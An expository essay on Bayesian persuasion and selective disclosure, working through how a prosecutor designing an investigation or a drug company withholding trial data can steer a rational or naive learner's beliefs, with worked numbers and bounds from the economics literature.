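# How Far Whoever Chooses a Learner's Evidence Can Steer Its Beliefs

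## Learners, priors and the ways of choosing evidence

Selecting evidence is a way of influencing beliefs without lying. A prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order, a company picks the studies it sends to a regulator, and an engineer picks the documents on which a language model trains. In each case one party, the chooser, decides what evidence another party, the learner, gets. The learner may be a person, a statistical model or a language model. Economists call the chooser the "sender" and the learner the "receiver". They use the term "information design" for the theory of how a sender should arrange what others will learn to influence what they do. Computer scientists study a rougher version called data poisoning, which means adding, deleting or altering training data to change what a model learns. How far a chooser can steer a learner also matters to overseers, the people or models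 that must judge the work or advice of an AI that may know more than they do.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, found that a sender can often gain, within a strict limit, by persuading someone who reasons perfectly and knows that he arranged the evidence to sway her. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, had worried about a "clever arguer" who may make only true statements but may leave things out, and who seems able to make a listener believe anything if there are enough signs to pick from. Which of these situations a learner is in depends largely on what she knows about how the evidence was chosen.

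### Odds and likelihood ratios

A learner's prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use in odds. A judge who puts the chance of guilt at 0.3 puts the chance of innocence at 0.7, so her odds are 3 to 7. Suppose a laboratory report arrives that would certainly appear if the defendant were guilty, and would appear three times in seven if he were innocent. The report is then 7/3 times as probable under guilt as under innocence. That number is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is to multiply:

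posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 3/7 × 7/3 = 1

The odds are now even, which is a posterior of 0.5.

A large likelihood ratio can still leave a small posterior if the prior is low. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the standard example of a condition that affects 1% of people and a test that comes back positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 0.16. When several pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three pieces with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8.

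### Why posteriors average to the prior

Before the laboratory report arrives, the judge can already list the posteriors she might end up with. Weighted by their probabilities, these must average to her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility; statisticians know it as the martingale property. For a hypothesis H and possible results s, the proof takes two lines:

sum over s of P(s) × P(H given s) = sum over s of P(H and s)

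= P(H), because exactly one of the results will occur.

In the judge's case, the incriminating report has probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and its absence, which would prove innocence, has probability 0.4. The average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Liang explains the intuition by asking why, if you expect more information to change your mind, you haven't changed it already.

Conversely, any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior has a test that produces it. The probability of a result in a given state is the state's posterior probability after that result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the state's prior probability. A chooser who wants the judge's belief in guilt to be 0.5 six times in ten needs a report that appears with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 under guilt and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 under innocence, as the laboratory report does.

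The average of a rational learner's possible later beliefs must equal its current belief, but one direction of change can be much more likely than the other. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) points out that forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline tend to drift steadily down, and that this drift can be rational. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening this month, split equally between the two halves. There is a 5% chance that it happens in the first half and the forecast jumps to 1. Otherwise the forecast falls to about 0.053. The average is still 0.10, even though the forecast falls 95% of the time. Someone choosing the learner's evidence can use the same skew. If the learner's belief starts at 0.3, the chooser could design a test with a 99% chance of raising it, but only to about 0.303, and a 1% chance of dropping it to zero.

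The total movement expected in a belief is also limited. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current belief. They show that a Bayesian's expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty. The judge starts with uncertainty 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so no sequence of evidence, however long, can give her an expected total movement above 0.21. The laboratory report accounts for 0.06 of that 0.21.

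The guarantee that a learner's beliefs won't drift on average is weaker than it sounds, because the average is taken under her own prior. If 60 in 100 such defendants are guilty, the incriminating report will turn up about 77% of the time instead of 60%, and the judge's posteriors will average 0.386. Anyone who knows the true rate can predict this drift, although the judge doesn't expect it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove more generally, in *Information Validates the Prior*, that someone with a different prior expects a more informative test to bring the learner's belief, on average, closer to their own. With only two possible states, this holds for any test. A prosecutor at 0.6 and a defence lawyer at 0.1 can therefore both expect the same laboratory report to move the judge's belief towards theirs. This is mildly reassuring about wrong priors, since the learner's belief drifts, on average,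 towards that of whoever is right. But the result assumes that the learner knows what test the evidence came from.

That assumption is separate from Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) distinguishes updating by Bayes' rule on a subjective picture of the experiment from updating correctly on the experiment as stated. A learner can apply the rule correctly but use the wrong likelihood ratios.

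### What a chooser can control

The choosers in the literature hold quite different powers, and it matters which one is in play.

- A chooser may design the test before anyone knows the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, what forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but the law then obliges him to report the full outcome.
- When results already exist, he may pick which true ones to show. In older economic models, which Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast with their own, the sender has to tell the truth but can stop short of the whole truth.
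- He may delete or duplicate records in a data set. A record worth a likelihood ratio of 2 counts as 4 if a learner meets it twice and takes the copies for independent observations.
- He may choose the order of the evidence and when it stops. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so order alone cannot move an exact Bayesian who sees everything. It can matter to one who acts before the end, or whose updating is imperfect.
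- He may inject material, that is, write new items and place them among those the learner will read. At this point the ban on lying may lapse, because nothing forces the new items to be true.

A chooser may well combine these powers. Someone who designs many small studies and then shows only the favourable ones is using two of them, and the selection is much harder for an outsider to see than the design.

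### Knowing how the evidence was chosen

A friend who bets on football talks only about his wins. He is either a good tipster, who wins two bets in three, or a bad one, who wins one in three. A listener thinks the two equally likely. The friend mentions three wins.

Suppose a friend tells two listeners about three bets he won. Both listeners start with even odds that he is a good tipster rather than a bad one, and a good tipster is twice as likely to win each bet. The first listener treats the three wins as a fair sample, multiplies 2 × 2 × 2 to get odds of 8 to 1, and believes with probability 0.89 that he is good. The second knows that he placed ten bets and mentions every win, so she infers seven losses. Each loss halves the odds, which brings them to 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gets these two figures from ten flips of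 a biased coin.

The first listener is selection-naive, meaning she treats chosen evidence as if it had arrived by chance. The second is selection-aware, meaning she knows, or correctly models, how the friend chose what to say. Yudkowsky advises conditioning on the speaker having said a thing, given the rule he follows, instead of on the thing alone. The rule can matter a great deal. If the friend always mentions exactly one win from his ten bets when he has any, hearing about a win gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.02, because even a bad tipster will have a win to mention 98% of the time.

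A learner can safely ignore how a report was selected if the learner was equally likely to hear it in every situation in which it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern (2003) study it in *Updating Probabilities*. The Monty Hall puzzle shows how easily it fails. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and we can suppose he opens door 3 half the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2 in favour of door 2, so the contestant should switch, but someone who conditions only on "no car behind door 3" sees no reason to. Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds rather infrequently, and that in some realistic settings no rule of reporting could satisfy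 it.

How far a chooser can steer a learner depends mostly on whether she accounts for how he selects the evidence. If she is a Bayesian who does, Bayes plausibility lets him spread her possible beliefs around her prior but not shift their average, by her own reckoning. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the judge knows which test the prosecutor ran and can verify whatever he discloses, letting him conceal results doesn't change the possible equilibrium outcomes. A naive listener's belief that her friend is a good tipster, by contrast, can only rise or stay the same. If he is a bad tipster who places ten bets and reports every win but no losses, she will on average end up 88% sure that he is good. A chooser with more evidence to select from can mislead a naive listener further. Davis notes that a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still give about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips,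 which is plenty for a reporter who wants a trusting audience to think it favours tails.

Neither intelligence nor access to the facts neatly separates people who allow for how their evidence was selected from those who don't. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told laboratory participants in Bonn exactly how a computer would select their evidence, and checked that they understood. Participants estimated the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. After they first guessed "above 100" or "below 100", the computer showed them every number on the side they had guessed and hid some or all of the rest. In one task the visible numbers averaged 130. The correct estimate was 110, because participants could infer that the two hidden numbers were below 100 and so 70 on average. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group who saw a 70 in place of each hidden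 number. Across three versions of the experiment, 60% of participants were best described as either fully Bayesian or fully neglectful of the hidden numbers, with the others scattered around and between. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help, but a reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. This suggests that much of the failure occurs because people never think of the missing evidence.

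A statistical model fitted to whatever records it receives is naive in a stricter sense, because the fitting doesn't correct for how the records got there unless the designer builds in an account of that process. Language models are harder to classify, and they may not follow Bayes' rule closely. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, could predict the models' revisions from their starting beliefs, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports order effects and overreaction.

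To correct for selection, the second listener needed to know the number of bets and the friend's reporting rule, and real choosers seldom publish either. A listener can also be wrong to suspect selection. If the friend had settled in advance which three bets he would report, win or lose, 0.89 would have been the right answer and 0.06 a bad mistake. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument. Sometimes the learner doesn't need to correct for selection at all. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), a jury that naively treats a selected record as random still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both litigants produce evidence.

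### Three measures of steering

Saying that a chooser "steered" a learner can mean that he moved her belief on average, pushed it past some threshold, or changed what she did. Even in small examples, he can do one of these without another.

By Bayes plausibility, the laboratory report leaves the judge's belief unchanged on average. Yet her belief has a 60% chance of reaching 0.5, so if she convicts at even odds, the report turns a certain acquittal into a 60% chance of conviction. The prior and the threshold together set a ceiling on that chance. If she convicts only at 0.9, the same report moves her belief just as far but does not change the verdict. In contrast to the judge's zero average movement, three wins move the friend's naive listener a long way, from 0.5 to 0.89, but if she would stake money only at 0.9, the friend gains nothing.

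A threshold in belief is therefore different from a change in decision, which depends on what the learner has at stake as well as on the evidence. It also depends on whether her options are discrete. Kamenica and Gentzkow attribute the prosecutor's advantage to the verdict jumping from acquittal to conviction while belief changes smoothly. If a learner instead bets an amount proportional to her probability, the bet changes smoothly too. A chooser who cares only about the size of the bet then cannot raise it on average if she knows how he chose the evidence.

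Average movement is the natural measure when the learner is naive or the experimenter has a control group, as in Enke's task, where selection shifted the median answer by 10 points. But it can hide how the movement is distributed. An average shift of 0.05 could mean that everyone in a population moved slightly and no decisions changed, or that one person in ten moved by half the scale.

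## A prosecutor who designs the investigation

The laboratory report that moved the judge from 0.3 to 0.5 comes from the example Kamenica and Gentzkow use to introduce their theory. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise. She therefore convicts when her belief in guilt is above 0.5, and we assume she also convicts at exactly 0.5. She and the prosecutor share a prior of 0.3, and she sees both which investigation he chose and everything it finds.

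If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. His best choice is the laboratory report. Out of 100 defendants, it comes back "guilty" for all 30 guilty ones and for 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, or 30 more. The judge knows that half of those 60 people are innocent, but she convicts them all because acquitting would be no better at even odds.

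Kamenica and Gentzkow point out two features that make this investigation the best one for the prosecutor. When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because clearing a guilty defendant would lose the prosecutor a conviction. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she were any surer of guilt, the prosecutor could let the report implicate a few more innocent people and she would still convict.

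The prosecutor has not deceived the judge or left her worse off. If she acquitted all 100 defendants, she would be right 70 times. With the report, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right 70 times. She learns a good deal from the report but gains nothing, because the prosecutor designed it so that only the prosecution would benefit. A rational learner can always ignore what she hears, so Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be involved.

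### A ceiling on persuasion

The 60% is an instance of a general limit. Suppose a learner starts at p and will act once her belief reaches some higher value q. Let c be the chance that it gets there. Her possible posteriors average to p. The cases where she reaches q contribute at least c × q to that average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. So

c × q ≤ p, which means c ≤ p/q

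For the judge this is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The prosecutor's investigation reaches the limit exactly, so no cleverer one exists.

This ceiling counts true and false hypotheses together. An innocent defendant would want to know the chance that the prosecutor gets the judge to q when the accusation is false. To move her from p to q, a result must multiply her odds by at least

k = q(1 − p) / ((1 − q)p)

Every result that gets her there is therefore at least k times as probable under guilt as under innocence. Under guilt, the probabilities of all such results add up to at most 1. Under innocence they add up to at most 1/k:

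chance of reaching q when the hypothesis is false ≤ p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, this gives 3/7, the prosecutor's rate of false reports. Statisticians use the same limit. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) states that, at a fixed sample size, the probability of misleading evidence of strength k is at most 1/k. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives a version for experimenters who check their results repeatedly.

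One test reaches both ceilings. It always comes back positive when the hypothesis is true, and it comes back positive with the probability just given when the hypothesis is false.

| Starting belief p | Belief needed q | Highest chance of reaching q | Highest chance if the hypothesis is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 60% | 42.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 10% | 5.3% |
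| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.3% | 0.28% |

In the last row, the chooser has almost no power. A learner who starts at 0.05 and acts only at 0.95 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361. The chooser can get her there 5.3% of the time, but revealing the truth would get her there 5% of the time. More generally, if her threshold is q, the probability that he convinces her is at most 1/q times her prior probability that the hypothesis is true. With a threshold of 0.5, he can get twice as many convictions as the truth would give him, while with a threshold of 0.95 he can get only about a twentieth more.

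This suggests that the judge's weakness is her low standard of proof. If she could commit in advance to convicting only when the probability of guilt reaches 0.9, the prosecutor would have to order a much more accurate investigation. She would then convict 3.3 innocent defendants in every 100 cases instead of 30, and would be right about 97% of the time. But she has to commit in advance, because without a rule she would prefer to convict once a report had left the probability at 0.6.

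### Reading the answer off a graph

The p/q formula applies when the chooser wants to move a learner's belief past one threshold. For other aims, there is a graphical method called concavification.

We can graph the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt, which runs from 0 to 1. He gets 0 for an acquittal and 1 for a conviction, so the graph stays at 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1 and stays there. If a test produces a posterior of either 0 or 0.5, we join the points on the graph at those two beliefs with a straight line. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the line's height at the prior is the prosecutor's expected payoff from the test. At the prior of 0.3, that height is 0.6. For a fully revealing test, the line joins the points at 0 and 1, and its height at the prior is only 0.3.

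The best the prosecutor can do is the highest point that any such line reaches above the prior. Plotting these highest points for every prior gives a curve that lies over the graph like a string pulled tight across its top. For the prosecutor, this curve rises in a straight line from a height of 0 at a prior of 0 to a height of 1 at a prior of 0.5, then stays flat. He should aim for the posteriors where the curve touches the graph on either side of the prior, and Bayes' rule gives the test that produces them.

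*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) bounds the roof from above. Any straight line that never dips below the payoff graph caps what the chooser can get. For a single threshold q, one such line starts at zero and reaches 1 at q, so its height at p is p/q. This proves the p/q limit again without considering any particular test.

The method is much older than the prosecutor example. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the late 1960s. The worry then was that the way Americans negotiated might reveal what was in their arsenal.

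A chooser gains nothing when the roof touches the graph at the prior. This happens if the judge starts at 0.5 or above, since she convicts anyway and evidence could only put the conviction at risk. It also happens whenever the payoff graph is concave, flattening as belief rises, because the chooser then loses more when evidence lowers the learner's belief than he gains when it raises it. If the graph curves the other way, he should reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a condition that doesn't require drawing the graph. The chooser gains if there is something he would want to tell the learner and a slight change in her belief would not change what she does.

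Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example shows how much the shape of the payoffs matters. A politician sets a policy at her best estimate of what is good for society. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the social optimum and some fixed extreme. If he puts more than half the weight on the social optimum, he does best to commission a fully revealing study, and if he puts less than half on it, he does best to commission none. He never gains by commissioning a slanted study. Industries do seem to fund slanted studies, and Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this could be because the intended audience isn't fully rational, the funders can't commit to leaving the results alone, or the real payoffs have a different shape.

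### How far belief moves on average

A learner's belief stays the same on average, but individual reports can move it up or down. For two hypotheses, the expected size of the change is at most 2p(1 − p), where p is the learner's starting belief in one of them. The change reaches this maximum when the evidence reveals the truth, because belief then moves all the way to 0 or 1. It rises by 1 − p with probability p and falls by p with probability 1 − p, which gives an average change of 2p(1 − p). For the judge, the maximum is 0.42. The prosecutor's report moves her belief by 0.2 with probability 0.6 and by 0.3 with probability 0.4, an average of 0.24. The belief of a learner who starts at 0.05 can move by at most 0.095 on average.

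When the evidence is weak, a second bound is tighter. It depends on how much information the evidence conveys, meaning the expected fall in the learner's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If the evidence conveys I nats, the average change in belief is at most the square root of I/2. Nats are the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely conveys about 0.693 nats, or one bit.

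The proof uses an argument from *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (Neyman, 2012). It compares the actual joint probabilities of hypothesis and result with what they would be if the result were independent of the hypothesis. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities by the square root of 2I. That sum equals the average total change in the learner's probabilities. With two hypotheses, whatever one gains the other loses, so the total counts each change twice, and halving it gives the bound.

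Evidence that conveys 0.01 bit, or 0.0069 nats, can therefore move belief by at most about 0.06 on average. This bound is nearly exact for a learner at 0.5, since a test that is right about 56% of the time conveys roughly 0.01 bit and moves her belief by about 0.06 whichever way it comes out. Splitting a batch of evidence into small pieces does not avoid the limit, because the limit applies to the whole batch.

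I don't find the number very reassuring. The bound scales with the square root of the information, so cutting the information a hundredfold lowers the bound only tenfold. A small shift in belief can also be enough to change a decision. If the judge starts at 0.49, the prosecutor can get her to 0.5 with probability 0.98, even though her belief moves by only about 0.02 on average.

### When the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's prior

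Under the prosecutor's best investigation, a "guilty" report raises the judge's belief exactly to her threshold, with no margin for error. If her prior is really 0.29, the report raises it only to 0.488, so she acquits everyone and the conviction rate drops from 60% to zero.

The prosecutor can guard against this problem and lose few convictions. If he thinks the judge's prior could be as low as 0.25, he can design the investigation to falsely report 1/3 of innocent defendants as guilty, instead of 3/7. Any judge with a prior of 0.25 or above will then convict on a "guilty" report. If 30% of defendants are guilty, he gets convictions in 53% of cases instead of 60%.

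*Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a prosecutor who knows even less. He knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants, but not how many are guilty. The figure could be as low as 20%, if all the earlier prosecutors sought as many convictions as possible, so that half of those convicted were guilty and nobody acquitted was. It could be as high as 70%, if they all sought acquittals, so that everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted. The judge knows the true figure. Rosenthal has the prosecutor plan for 20%, with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent. This guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%, and gives 47.5% if the true figure is 30%. The guarantee depends on there being only two possible states, guilt and innocence. Rosenthal finds that with two actions and more than two states, no plan is sure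 to do as well as whatever produced the past record.

The sender in Kosterina's *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022) also plans for the worst prior, and hedges by inducing the action he wants in more states of the world.

A chooser who meets many learners with the same prior can learn that prior instead of hedging. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a designer, such as an online platform, that faces a stream of people who share a prior it doesn't know. The designer guesses a prior and sends a signal that would leave someone with that prior exactly undecided. The person's action then shows whether the guess was too high or too low. Each informative action can halve the remaining range, so ten of them narrow it to about a thousandth of the whole scale. Over T encounters, the designer's total loss compared with knowing the prior from the start grows only in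 proportion to log T. When people have just two actions to choose from, a modified search reduces this to log log T. Keeping one's prior private therefore gives little protection against a chooser who can watch what similar people do.

The judge's prior can also be wrong, which matters more than the prosecutor not knowing it. The 60% ceiling, like the judge's average posterior, is calculated from her prior, so it may not hold if that prior is wrong. If just 10% of defendants are guilty, the same investigation leads her to convict 49% of them, and almost four in five of the people she convicts are innocent, although she thinks only half are. The companion bound, that an innocent defendant's chance of conviction is at most 3/7, still holds however wrong her prior is about the true rate, because the proof uses only her starting odds and the test's actual error rates.

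When chooser and learner openly disagree, there is usually more room for persuasion. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives conditions under which a sender can gain for almost every pair of priors, even where he could gain nothing if the two shared a prior. Kamenica finds this striking because it includes learners who are already mistaken in the sender's favour, whom he might be expected to leave alone. If there are only two hypotheses and the learner's response is proportional to belief, he should leave them alone, because he expects any evidence to pull them towards his own view. With that kind of response, he can gain only if there are more hypotheses, so that he can inform the learner about some and stay vague about others.

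The prosecutor may also be unsure about the judge's threshold. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows that a very small uncertainty about the learner's preferences lowers the sender's payoff very little, except in special cases. If the judge might need 0.51 instead of 0.5, a prosecutor who plans for 0.51 wins convictions in 58.8% of cases. The paper's exception is a job candidate who chooses her referees. A recruiter can reject her, offer a short contract or offer the long one she wants, and if he is certain she is qualified, he is almost indifferent between the two contracts. If he is exactly indifferent and breaks ties in her favour, references that fully reveal whether she is qualified give her an expected payoff of 0.5. If he prefers the short contract by any amount, no references will get her the long one, and her payoff is below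 0.1.

### What else the judge knows

Suppose the judge has already heard a witness the prosecutor didn't arrange. The testimony moves her belief in the defendant's guilt to 0.8 one time in six and to 0.2 otherwise, which averages to the prior of 0.3. At 0.8 she convicts without further evidence. At 0.2 the prosecutor can get a conviction at most 40% of the time. His highest overall conviction rate therefore falls from 60% to 50%, even if he can tailor his investigation to what the witness said. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) studies the general form of this restriction, in which the learner's final beliefs must average to her initial beliefs, and those must average to the prior. Because the roof over the payoff graph is concave, earlier information can lower the highest average payoff the prosecutor can achieve but never raise it.

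If the prosecutor cannot see what the judge has learned elsewhere, he can do no better than this, but he may be able to learn about it over time. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) describes a sender who works out from a learner's actions how informative her outside source is, provided the source stays the same. Evidence that arrives after the prosecutor's report also helps the judge, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a small amount would make her better off because the report leaves her exactly undecided.

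All these limits assume that she knows how the investigation works. Suppose she thinks it implicates one innocent defendant in ten. A "guilty" report then raises her probability of guilt to 0.81. The prosecutor could have the laboratory return "guilty" for everybody, and she would convict everybody. The p/q ceiling still describes what she expects, but it no longer limits what he can do. A judge who hears many cases might become suspicious, since she expects "guilty" in 37 of every 100 and gets it in all of them, but a juror who hears only one case can't make that comparison.

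### When the prosecutor can't bind himself

The prosecutor also has to stick to the investigation he announced and report whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption by citing institutions that come close to enforcing it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the United States Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the unfavourable evidence. Major medical journals accept randomised trials only if the organisers registered them before enrolling anyone. Kamenica adds that schools can publish a grading policy. The prosecutor can still order further tests after seeing the first result, as long as the judge sees those as well, because the whole sequence then counts as one large investigation.

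It matters more if he can tamper with the report. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, find that a sender's payoff can drop suddenly as the probability that he can influence a study's report rises. Suppose the judge knows that, with probability x, the prosecutor writes the report himself and always writes "guilty". As long as x is no more than 3/7, he can compensate by ordering a stricter investigation and still get 60% convictions. Once x passes 3/7, there are too many false "guilty" reports even if the investigation is perfect, so the judge stops believing any of them and convictions fall to zero.

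The prosecutor might instead run extra tests in secret and show only the ones that help him. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that he can never beat his full-commitment payoff this way, and that he may fall short of it if the judge is unsure how many extra tests he could run. Secret tests are no use to him when the only verdicts are conviction and acquittal, because nothing could change the judge's mind after an "innocent" result and she already convicts after a "guilty" one. If she also has a third, intermediate option, the best initial test may lead her to choose it, and he would then be tempted to look for one more favourable result. A judge who suspects this discounts what she sees. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) drops even the public first test and finds that, under fairly general conditions, there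 is still an equilibrium in which the prosecutor gets exactly his full-commitment payoff and the judge correctly allows for the results he may have kept back.

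## An applicant who withholds part of a data set

Unlike a prosecutor designing an investigation, a company seeking approval for a drug usually knows the results when it decides what to send the regulator. It may not invent patients, but it can leave some out. Suppose the company wants approval whether or not the drug works, and the regulator is selection-aware. How much the company can still gain by withholding data depends mostly on whether the regulator knows how much data it started with.

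### When silence gives everything away

Suppose the company has a single test score for its drug, which is 30, 60 or 90 with equal probability, and the regulator rates the drug at the score she expects. If companies never showed their scores, she would rate every drug at 60, so a company with a 90 would show it. Only companies with a 30 or a 60 would then withhold their scores, so she would lower her rating for their drugs to 45, and companies with a 60 would start showing theirs. That would leave only companies with a 30 withholding their scores, and she would rate their drugs at 30. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. The company cannot mislead the regulator, even though no law forces it to disclose anything.

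The argument needs the regulator to know that the company has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when it might have none, and Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, give a small version of his model in which a professor negotiates his salary with a dean. Half of all professors have no evidence of their worth, and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The last quarter have bad news, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30. The dean wants to pay each professor what he is worth. Those with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news keep quiet, and because the dean can't tell them from the professors who have nothing to show, she pays both groups their average worth:

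(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50

Hiding a rejection therefore raises a professor's salary by 20. Professors with no evidence lose 10 each, and since there are twice as many of them as there are professors hiding rejections, the average salary is still 60. The gain from hiding shrinks as fewer professors have no evidence. If only one professor in ten had nothing to show, with the rest split evenly between good and bad news, a professor who stayed silent would earn about 35, not much more than one who admitted to a rejection.

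### Imitating a better drug

Dye's professor has at most one piece of evidence, but a company may have thousands of results and can drop any of them. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, works out what the company should do when the data set is so large that chance hardly affects the proportions in it. The true state of the world determines how often each kind of result occurs. The company knows the state and how much data it has, but the regulator knows neither. She can check that the results in the file are real but not that the file is complete.

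Suppose a drug is either effective, in which case 80% of patients do well, or weak, in which case 40% do. A company with a weak drug has data on 800 patients, of whom 320 did well and 480 did badly. It submits all 320 successes but only 80 of the failures, a sixth of them. The submitted file has 400 patients and a success rate of 80%, which is what an effective drug would have produced in a trial half the size.

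The regulator can learn nothing from the proportions in this file. It came either from an effective drug with 400 patients or from a weak one with 800, so she has to ask how likely each of those amounts was. Let g(n) be the probability density she gives to a company having n patients. If everyone submits the largest file that looks like an effective drug's, then for a file of n patients

posterior odds = prior odds × g(n) / (2 × g(2n))

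g(2n) is multiplied by 2 because companies with weak drugs submit files that span only half the range, so the files are twice as dense there.

Suppose she starts at even odds. She thinks any number of patients up to 1,000 is possible and 500 is most likely, with the density falling in a straight line to zero on both sides. Gao uses the same triangular shape.

| Patients in the file, 80% of whom did well | Patients a weak-drug company would need | Regulator's belief that the drug is effective |
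|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 20% |
| 300 | 600 | 27% |
| 400 | 800 | 50% |
| 450 | 900 | 69% |
| 500 or more | 1,000 or more | 100% |

A regulator who took the 400 patients for a complete sample would be almost certain that the drug works, while the regulator who accounts for the selection stays at 50%. If a learner has no idea that anyone is hiding facts, there may be no limit to how far the hiding can distort her beliefs. *Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) proves this for one family of models.

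Gao calls this arrangement an imitation equilibrium. Each applicant submits either everything or a file that looks like the complete data set of some better state. Gao shows that applicants never gain by submitting a file that matches no complete data set. If the company dropped all its failures, for example, a file with 320 successes and no failures would fit neither kind of drug, so the regulator would know it was incomplete. An outsider therefore can't detect the withholding by looking for odd proportions in the submitted data, and needs some idea of how much data there should be.

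Companies with weak drugs get an average rating of 28%, when full information would give them zero, and those with the most data gain most. Companies with effective drugs average 72% instead of 100%. Those with more than 500 patients lose nothing, because no weak-drug company could match them. But an honest company with an effective drug and 200 patients ends up at 20%, well below the regulator's initial 50%, and it cannot prove that it left nothing out.

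The two averages still balance at the prior of 50%, as Bayes plausibility requires, but the approval rate need not be 50%. If the regulator approves at a belief of 50% or more, and companies keep submitting the same files, she approves 68% of effective drugs and 8% of weak ones, or 38% of all applications. With full information she would approve half, so applicants as a group win fewer approvals because they are free to withhold. A company that could commit in advance to what it discloses, as the prosecutor can, would provide no evidence and always win approval, because the regulator starts at her threshold. But a company that already has its results can't credibly promise to withhold all of them.

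### The price of imitation

The weak-drug company lost half its data because successes are twice as common with an effective drug, and it ran out of them first. The general rule follows in the same way. To submit m results in the proportions of a better state, an applicant needs m times the better state's frequency of every outcome. If it starts with n results, then for each outcome

m ≤ n × (frequency in the true state) / (frequency in the better state)

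The tightest of these limits comes from the outcome with the largest likelihood ratio, r, in favour of the better state. Imitating that state shrinks the data set from n observations to n/r. Gao proves that these largest ratios, one for each pair of states, are the only features of the outcome frequencies that affect the equilibrium.

A regulator can raise r by asking for more detail. Suppose she makes companies record whether each success was a cure or an improvement. With an effective drug, 40% of patients are cured and another 40% improve, while with a weak one, 10% are cured and another 30% improve. The success rates are still 80% and 40%, but r is now 4, so a weak-drug company with 800 patients can build a convincing file of only 200. More detail never hurts the regulator in Gao's model, but it helps only if it increases one of the ratios.

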